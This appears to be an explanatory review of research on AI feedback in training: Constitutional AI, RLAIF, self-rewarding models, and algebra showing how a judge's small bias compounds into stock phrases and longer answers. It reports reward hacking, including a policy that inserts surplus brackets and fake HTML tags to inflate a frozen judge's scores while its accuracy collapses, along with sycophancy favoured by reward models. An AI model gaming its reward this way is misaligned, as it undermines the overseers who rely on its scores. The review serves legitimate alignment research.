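# Do AI models amplify their own quirks when they supply their own training rewards?

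## How a model can supply its own training reward, and when a habit grows

Large language models are trained in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, and much of this second stage uses rewards. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first, people supplied the scores, either directly or through a program trained to predict their choices. Since 2022, developers have used language models for much of the scoring, sometimes a model closely related to the one being trained and sometimes the same model.

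Such a loop could amplify habits that nobody asked for, such as a stock phrase, a tendency to give long answers or a leaning towards certain opinions. If the model that gives the rewards scores one of these habits a little too high, training makes the habit more common, and the next round of training may start from the changed model.

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares the policy's answers to produce the training signal. A *quirk* is a habit of style, length or value that people did not ask for and would not choose. *Amplification* means that a quirk becomes more frequent or stronger from one training round to the next, beyond its starting level.

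### Human feedback and AI feedback

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, called the *preference model* or reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks the first answer depends on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

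Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the term. In that paper, the judge model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and a preference model learned from the judge's choices on harmlessness and from people's choices on helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, also tested a method without a preference model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 and the rating is used as the reward.

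Two training algorithms recur in this literature. The first is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to a reference copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. The pairs can come from people or from a judge.

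*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model being trained writes a group of answers to one question (64 in that work), and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because only relative scores matter, a small but consistent bonus for a habit has an effect whenever a group includes both answers that show the habit and answers that don't.

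### How close the judge stands to the policy

The judge closest to the model being trained is the current version of that model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write several answers to each prompt and score them, then used DPO to train it to prefer the best answer over the worst. Each round started from the model produced by the previous round.

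The judge can also be a frozen copy of the initial policy. It shares all of the policy's habits at the start of training, but it stays fixed while training changes the policy. Lee and colleagues used this setup on a helpfulness task, with the same saved version of Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small as judge and initial policy. Human raters preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time.

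Models of the same family are the next closest. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on the preferences of the much larger PaLM 2 Large. One model may also be derived from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs. Unrelated models from other developers are more distant, and people are the most distant.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured part of this scale in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models, the students, to imitate answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had judges compare the students. Their score is how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score was 23.6% when the judge was the model that had written the training answers, 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as that model, and 2.8% when it came from another series in the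 same family.

The trend is clear, but those students learned by imitation, so the figures measure a judge's bias and don't show what happens when that bias becomes a reward. The score also misses any preference that two judges share. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% against each other with one type of student and 1.7% with another. That could mean that neither judge was biased, or that both were biased in the same direction, so a judge from a different company may be less independent than it seems.

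Closeness in any case only makes a shared habit likelier. Human raters have biases too, and a reward fitted to their picks inherits them.

Loops also differ in whether the source of the reward changes while the policy trains:

| Training loop | Source of the reward | Does the source change? | Where a new round starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Preference model fitted to AI and human picks | No | Single run |
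| Lee and colleagues, main setup | Preference model fitted to PaLM 2 Large's picks | No | Single run |
| Lee and colleagues, direct scoring | Frozen PaLM 2 Extra-Small | No | Single run |
| *DeepSeekMath*, iterative version | Reward model trained on checks of correctness | Yes, it trains on the new policy's answers | Last round's policy |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | Yes, automatically | Last round's policy |

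A good reason to update a preference model is that it learns from the early policy's answers, and as the policy changes it has to score text unlike anything it trained on. Lee and colleagues call this staleness, and they mention that a new preference model can be trained on the latest answers from time to time. The standard for judging answers stays the same if the labels still come from an unchanged judge, or from a check of whether the mathematics is right, as in *DeepSeekMath*, whereas in self-rewarding training it changes with the policy.

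### Three questions that come apart

Three questions need to be kept separate: whether a habit grows in the policy's answers, whether the judge comes to score it higher, and whether people agree with the judge. Any combination of results is possible in a single experiment.

Answer length in the Google experiments is a mild example of a habit growing during training. Policies trained on AI feedback wrote longer answers than the baseline, but so did policies trained on human feedback, so the increase was not specific to AI feedback. The habit grew even though the preference models stayed fixed throughout. People still preferred the trained policies after Lee and colleagues corrected for length, which suggests that the longer answers did not undo the gain in quality.

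A much worse case comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on school mathematics problems, with a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as judge. They gave the judge the correct answers, but a model a third of its size still learned to add surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its scores rose sharply while its accuracy fell from an early peak. When the trained model was the same size as the judge, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and rose to 55.5% with the penalty. Because the judge never changed, the collapse came entirely from the trained model finding what the judge overrated.

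When answers are clearly right or wrong, researchers can measure this kind of failure with the *judge–truth gap*, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. No such measure exists for style and values, so researchers have to compare the judge's ratings with people's. A judge shows *self-preference* when it rates its own text, or similar text, higher than its quality warrants, and this can cause a judge–truth gap.

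### What the algebra predicts

Most of these methods aim at the same target. The policy should earn a high reward, and it pays a price for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model it started from. The price is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

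Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / reference(y)]

Here y runs over all possible answers, π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, and r(y) is the reward. To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each π(y), add a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through these steps in a few lines. They give log π(y) = log reference(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

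best policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The reference supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward adjusts them. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie.

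The unknown constant cancels when we compare two answers. From this, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They also conclude that two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference. So if a judge rewards answers equally with or without a habit, training neither strengthens nor removes the habit.

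Now give the judge a bias. Suppose it scores each answer on quality and then adds a bonus δ whenever the answer contains a certain tic. Suppose too that quality has the same spread among answers with the tic as among answers without it. Sum the probabilities of the two groups under the best policy and divide one by the other. The quality terms cancel, and what remains is

new odds of the tic = old odds × exp(δ/β)

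where the odds are the share of answers with the tic divided by the share without.

Suppose δ/β = 0.5 and a tic appears in 2% of answers, so its odds start at 0.0204. One round multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises the tic to about 3.3% of answers. If each later round uses the newest model as its reference and the judge gives the same bonus, the odds grow by the same factor every round. The tic then reaches 20% of answers after five rounds and 75% after ten. If each round instead restarts from the original model with the same judge, the tic stays at about 3.3%, because every round solves the same problem.

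The growth is easy to miss early on. The first round adds little more than one percentage point, and the eighth adds twelve.

Compounding usually comes from *continual training*, in which each round begins from the previous round's model, but strictly it depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. If a round begins from the latest model while its penalty still refers to the original one, the optimum remains at 3.3%. The iterative recipe in *DeepSeekMath* begins each iteration from the latest model and also resets the reference to that model.

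*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that K rounds with a refreshed reference have the same optimum as one round from the original model with the penalty β cut to β/K. A developer who restarts from the original model every time but cuts the penalty to a tenth therefore gets in one round the 75% that would otherwise take ten.

Hardly any audit would notice a bias this small. Yuan and colleagues ran DPO with β = 0.1, so δ/β = 0.5 means a bonus of 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with that bonus would pick the answer with the tic 51.2% of the time between two otherwise equal answers. However, training usually stops well before the habit grows as much as the formula allows.

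### Where the simple picture bends

Such early stopping breaks the first assumption, that every round reaches its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues compared the prediction with real runs, in which a one-billion-parameter model learned to summarize Reddit posts and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. One run kept its reference throughout, and the other reset it every 200 steps under a penalty five times as strong. At the point where the two should have matched according to the formula, they earned roughly the same reward from the preference model used in training, but the larger reward model scored the run with resets clearly higher. The runs had learned different behaviour despite sharing a theoretical optimum, so the formula is a fair guide to how strongly a loop pushes a model but a poorer guide to which features of its text will change.

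The assumption of equal quality can also fail. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact condition without it. A habit grows if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is larger over the reference model's answers that show the habit than over those that don't. A habit can therefore grow even if answers that show it have a lower average reward. For example, if plain answers all score 0 in units of β, while 95% of answers with the habit score −0.2 and the other 5% score 3, answers with the habit average −0.04. But their average of exp(r/β) is about 1.8, compared with 1 for plain answers, so the habit grows because of a few high-scoring answers, and an audit that compares only mean scores would miss the problem.

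The reference must also produce the habit at least occasionally, because zero times any factor is still zero. Real training can produce new behaviour by updating weights that many answers share, which the formula ignores. Some developers now drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite recent models that did so for rewards based on fixed rules, where the risk is smaller than with a judge. Without β, training settles only at the top-scoring answers, so how far a habit grows depends on how long training runs.

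*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding updates can form a stable process, in which the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to count against amplification, and it differs from the worked example, where the starting odds remain a factor in the product after every round. But a stable loop can still converge on answers that all carry the tic, as the worked example does when it settles at 100%.

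The last assumption is a constant δ. Once the judge trains along with the policy, each round has its own bonus, and after K rounds the odds have grown by exp((δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K)/β). Small changes in the bonus add up quickly:

| How the rounds run | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart each time, δ/β stays at 0.5 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Continual, δ/β stays at 0.5 | 3.3% | 20% | 75% |
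| Restart each time, δ/β rises by 0.1 a round | 3.3% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Continual, δ/β rises by 0.1 a round | 3.3% | 40% | 99.6% |
| Continual, δ/β halves each round | 3.3% | 5.1% | 5.3% |

When the bonus keeps rising, the tic spreads even if the policy restarts every time, because the change persists in the judge. Restarting the policy therefore removes only one of the two routes to amplification, so experimenters who do this, as some did in 2026, also need to know whether the judge changed. The algebra doesn't determine whether δ will rise or fall. A reward equal to the model's own likelihood, for instance, increases for a given wording as that wording becomes more common, while a judge that keeps receiving fresh human labels may learn to score the tic lower.

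## Constitutional AI and its stock phrases, 2022–2023

In late 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in an experiment that trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant to handle harmful requests safely, without any human labels for harm. When they trained it for too long, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts.

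### How the training worked

Bai and colleagues started with an Anthropic assistant that went along with most requests because it had been trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest.

The assistant answered each prompt, criticized its own answer and rewrote it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommends an app, notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advises against the idea in its rewrite. Each critique and rewrite followed a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the assistant made four rewrites per prompt. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate.

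Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This stage used only imitation, with no reward. It was meant to let reinforcement learning start from a policy that already answered roughly as intended.

For the reward stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, read the conversation, both answers and one principle from a second list of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge was usually a pretrained model with no assistant training. Its label was the probability it gave each answer, such as 70% and 30%, rather than a single winner.

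A preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy using the preference model's scores as rewards, with nearly a million additional model-generated prompts.

People chose the more helpful answers and wrote the principles and worked examples given to the judge. Their feedback had also helped train the assistant that wrote the rewrites.

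In a second version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues used the helpful assistant as the judge because it reasoned better than a pretrained model. The policy had already learned to imitate rewrites from the same kind of assistant. Li and colleagues later found the strongest favouritism in this arrangement, but the Anthropic experiments didn't test whether it mattered.

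### What crowdworkers preferred, and what over-training did

Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 saved versions of the models. They judged the models trained on AI feedback to be less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm, even at the same level of helpfulness.

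The test somewhat favoured the new method. The older model was trained on human labels from an earlier project, in which workers often rewarded a model for dodging sensitive questions. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, so they marked the older model down for evasiveness that its training had encouraged.

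That model had its own stock phrases, answering sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this to workers rewarding evasive answers. So human feedback can also produce stock phrases, and the switch to AI feedback replaced one kind with another.

A new kind of quirk appeared with over-training. Some replies became too harsh, and others offered comfort nobody had asked for. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model rejected the idea and explained why, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

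Bai and colleagues compared this to the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had just measured at OpenAI. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then trained policies against the smaller models. The score from the stand-in first rose and then fell, while the score used in training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed a simple curve:

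true gain = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = a/b, when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem milder. A KL penalty had no more effect than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

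The experiment had no AI judge with its own preferences. The decline came from the gap between the learned reward and the source of its labels, and that gap exists whether people or models do the labelling.

### From a slight preference to a phrase in most answers

Bai and colleagues didn't trace the comforting phrases to a source, but the phrases may have come from their principles. One instruction for the rewrites was to produce what a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist would say". The judge was also told, in several of its principles, to prefer friendly, polite or cordial answers. Fine-tuning could have led the policy to include reassurance in some answers, and the judge could then have scored those answers slightly higher.

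A slight preference is enough. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a preference model learns about a habit only from mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the habit and the other doesn't. Suppose the two answers are otherwise equal and the judge gives the one with the phrase a probability p of being better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the phrase then earns a bonus δ of log(p/(1 − p)), and the earlier formula for the spread of a tic becomes

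new odds of the phrase = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the judge's odds are raised to the tenth power. If the phrase starts in 2% of answers, one training run could take it this far:

| Judge's preference for the answer with the phrase | Share of answers with the phrase at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 4% |
| 55% | 13% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 99% |

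Real runs usually stop before the optimum, and a different β would change the figures. But the steepness explains how training on labels that look nearly balanced can produce a model that uses a phrase in most of its answers. It also explains why over-training made the problem visible, since a longer run gets closer to the figures in the last column.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the rewards had favoured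 it and rarer on the others. The test used selection among finished answers instead of training.

A preference model can also exaggerate preferences in its labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On new test pairs built to differ mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across five such habits, including length and vagueness, the correlation with the habit was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. The test pairs were artificial, so the comparison with the training labels is loose, but it suggests that the table's starting preference may already be larger in the reward than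 in the labels.

### The remedies

Bai and colleagues describe several changes that seemed to help. They rewrote some principles to discourage replies that overreact or accuse the user. Three of the judge's 16 published principles include such a warning, for example against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". These warnings should directly lower the score of a scolding reply.

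None of the 16 principles discourages reassurance, and the judge could hardly use a principle to detect repetition across replies, because it reads only one pair of answers at a time. Telling users that they are valued may seem kind in any single reply and becomes a tic only when repeated across thousands. Human raters who compare pairs have the same limitation.

Using many principles should weaken any habit that depends on one particular wording. Suppose one principle makes the judge favour answers containing the phrase 80% of the time, while under the other 15 it favours them 50% of the time. Under the table's assumptions, using the first principle alone would put the phrase in almost every answer. Drawing from all 16 lowers the average preference to 51.9%, and the phrase appears in only about 4% of answers. Averaging can't remove a preference that all the principles share, or one that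 the judge would show under any instruction.

The form of the labels also mattered, because a hard label records only which answer won. If the judge gives the warmer of two equal answers a 60% chance every time, hard labels make it the winner every time, and the preference model learns a far larger lead than the judge's 60% implies. Soft labels keep the 60%. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard labels. They suspected the reason was that the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an option given a 70% chance was right about 70% of the time.

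Step-by-step reasoning removed this advantage. By the end, the judge's reasoning had usually settled on one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme replies. The remedy was to clamp the labels, moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest edge of that range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more.

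The Bradley–Terry model shows why clamping should help. A 99% label corresponds to a score lead of 4.6 points, an 80% label to 1.4 and a 60% label to 0.4. Smaller leads have much the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. But clamping doesn't change the direction of a bias, and in the table a steady 60% preference still puts the phrase in more than half of all answers.

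Bai and colleagues call these improvements qualitative. They didn't count how often the phrases appeared before and after each change, so the paper doesn't show which change helped most. Their samples suggest that the habit persisted. The paper prints six replies to one set of sensitive questions, from a model trained with step-by-step reasoning and, according to the paper's description of its main results, the 40–60% clamp. Three of the replies include the words "I'm here to support you". The words fit in a reply to a user with a violent husband, but they also appear in a reply to someone who asked whether Asians can be trusted.

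### AI labels against human labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback more directly, using the same tasks and training method for both. For summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained with neither kind of feedback 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and raters showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies side by side. On harmful prompts, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, against 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

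Lee and colleagues then repeated the summary task, replacing the PaLM 2 Large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was the same size as the policy. The smaller judge agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position again in 56% of cases, so they averaged its labels over both orders. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. The dialogue run that used a frozen copy of the initial policy as judge did about as well.

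A weak judge close to the policy can therefore improve it, at least over a single run with a fixed judge. But part of the improvement came from longer summaries, which averaged 164 characters after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. After correcting for length, the win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. The win rate for the policy trained with the small judge also fell to 59%.

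These runs also produced tics. Policies trained on either kind of feedback often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of summaries. Lee and colleagues suspected reward hacking and removed these symbols automatically before raters saw the text, so the win rates don't reflect them. Several summaries from AI-feedback policies also ended with "How do I get over this?", a question the original post hadn't asked. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality between the two kinds of policy, but it didn't measure how common the phrase was.

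A later review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), similarly concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on such tasks at a much lower cost but has many of the same problems.

### Early evidence that judges liked long answers

Length was the first of these problems that researchers measured in the judges themselves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

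That is a crude trick, and resistance to it doesn't prove that a judge is neutral about length. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary answers instead. On three creative writing prompts, GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers from the same model, and almost always did so when the difference was large. Longer answers may simply have been better, so they also compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people's choices in Anthropic's public preference data. Their measure was

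length bias = error rate when people chose the shorter answer − error rate when people chose the longer one

GPT-4's rate of disagreement with human choices was 32.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the shorter answer than when they had preferred the longer one. The gap for GPT-3.5 was 42.8 points.

People in this data also tended to choose longer answers, so a judge that matched their choices perfectly would still reward length but would score zero on this measure. The score captures only the extra bias that switching from human to AI labels would introduce. It can also miss a bias that appears only for certain differences in length, because it sorts pairs by which answer is longer, not by how much.

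Saito and colleagues were less worried about self-preference. They argued that in AI feedback both answers come from the same model, so a judge's preference for its own text would not favour either one. That is true if the judge favours all of a model's answers equally. But one answer can still match the judge's own habits more closely than the other, and training on the judge's choices could then make such answers more common.

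Models no longer all prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five newer models and found that most still leaned towards longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. GPT-4o and Claude marked down answers padded with filler. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time. A training loop could therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on its judge.

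### A small model that couldn't stop saying goodbye

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the model in the original study. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions. The model then criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful questions under Anthropic's principles, and Zhang fine-tuned a new model on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. The new model wrote two answers to each question, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 5,000 of these pairs instead of a preference model and reinforcement learning.

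The final model was safer but did worse on a test of conversation. On a set of harmful requests called HeX-PHI, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. The average score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

Some answers also failed to end. The model invited further questions, wished the user a great day with a smiley, and then repeated this in slightly different words. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the decline of models trained on model-written text, and attributes it to the first stage of training. Many of the self-written revisions contained repeated emojis, and the model seems to have turned that pattern into repeated sentences. Zhang proposes cleaning the revisions before training on them.

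If that diagnosis is right, the model learned the habit through imitation rather than from the reward. The experiment can't show whether the reward then strengthened it, because Zhang compared the final model only with the instruction-tuned baseline and didn't report how often the loops appeared before DPO. The preferences also came from GPT-4o rather than from the model being trained.

Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves because their output isn't good enough, and that larger models don't have this problem. But Zhang tested only one model of one size, which is thin evidence for that conclusion. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model Lee and colleagues used, improved when trained on its own judgments, without having to imitate its own revisions. The much larger Anthropic model still developed a stock phrase.

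## Self-rewarding models: longer answers and a drifting judge, 2024–2025

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the policy trained. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University let both change in a self-rewarding loop built on Meta's Llama 2 70B. After two rounds, the model's answers were better by most measures and more than twice as long.

### One model in two roles

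Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They also trained it to judge answers. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so they had an early version of the model write some. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 examples for training.

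Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the three scores were averaged.
4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Ties dropped out.
5. DPO trained the current model on these pairs, which produced the model for the next round.

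The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Each round started from the previous model, so a consistent bias in the judge could multiply the odds of a habit with each round.

Without the judging examples, the model's scores bunched at 4, most prompts yielded no usable pair, and the later models improved far less. The contrast between good and bad answers also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with a perfect score of 5, and no rejected answers, the model did no better than the baseline.

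The training also depended partly on an outside model. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with earlier ones, and Yuan and colleagues used the results to decide when to stop. An earlier Claude model had wrongly favored padded lists in tests by Zheng and colleagues, so some of the preference for longer answers may have come from Claude 2.

### What the scoring instructions favoured

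The judge added up points from a written rubric. An answer earned the first point for relevance, even if it contained "some irrelevant content". It earned the second for covering a substantial part of the question and the third for answering the basics usefully. The fourth required a well-organized answer that addressed the question "directly and comprehensively". Only the fifth required an answer "without extraneous information".

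Under these rules, leaving something out is riskier than adding too much. An incomplete answer can lose the second, fourth and fifth points, while a padded one should lose only the fifth, because the description of the fourth point allows "slight room for improvement in clarity, conciseness or focus".

The rubric also favoured a particular voice. To earn the fourth point, an answer had to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a useful answer that read like a knowledgeable person's blog post would score only three. The researchers asked for this voice, so in that sense it isn't a quirk. But they left the model to judge what an AI assistant sounds like, and the same model was then trained using those scores.

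The rubric's wording had a large effect on how well the model judged answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older rubric that asked the judge to pick one of five described levels of quality. With the same model as judge, its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 26.6% of the time under the older rubric and 65.1% under the new one. They didn't report how either rubric affected answer length, so it isn't clear how much of the later growth in length came from the rubric and how much from the model's own preferences.

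### Higher scores and longer answers

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Measure | First model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
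| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The improvement in judging is the best evidence against harmful drift. The second and third models were trained on no new examples of judging, yet their judgments matched people's slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues suggest the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions generally.

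That improvement was only three points, whereas the human-checked judging examples had earlier raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test also used answers written by people, so the model could get better at judging those and still overrate the long answers it had started to write itself. Of the answers the final judge gave a perfect 5, people had ranked only 43.2% as the best.

Answers grew 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second. The second round also had 75% more training pairs, which could explain the larger increase, so the trend towards longer answers may not have been accelerating. Yuan and colleagues noted the growth and said it might have contributed to the higher win rates. They also said they didn't yet know whether their method was open to reward hacking.

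The small declines in mathematics and factual recall are consistent with the same doubt. Yuan and colleagues describe most benchmark results as roughly unchanged and note that their training prompts had little to do with these tasks. Still, GPT-4's ratings improved while accuracy on questions with known answers fell slightly.

### The human check

Yuan and colleagues also compared each of the three models with a baseline trained only on the human-written examples, using answers to 50 randomly chosen instructions. Three of the authors judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. The later models beat the baseline by wider margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts.

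This makes it unlikely that the gains were only an artifact of using GPT-4 as the judge. But with 50 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way. The raters had also designed the method. The models' names were hidden, but anyone who knew that the later models wrote longer answers could often have guessed which was which.

Even independent raters might have had trouble separating quality from length, since people often choose longer answers too. A better test would have compared answers of similar length or asked raters whether the extra text was useful. The human check supports the claim that the answers improved, but it doesn't show how much of the extra length people wanted.

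### Did the growth come from self-judging?

Two later groups reran the plain method as a baseline for their own methods. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used two versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives mean answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters.

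| Run of the plain method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 | – |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |

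Answers got longer in every round of every run, but at different rates. In the Llama 3.1 run, they had almost stopped getting longer by the fourth round.

The Mistral-7B-Instruct run shows most clearly how longer answers can be mistaken for better ones. Its ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length between the two answers being compared, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. After the first round, the model gained wins mainly by writing longer answers.

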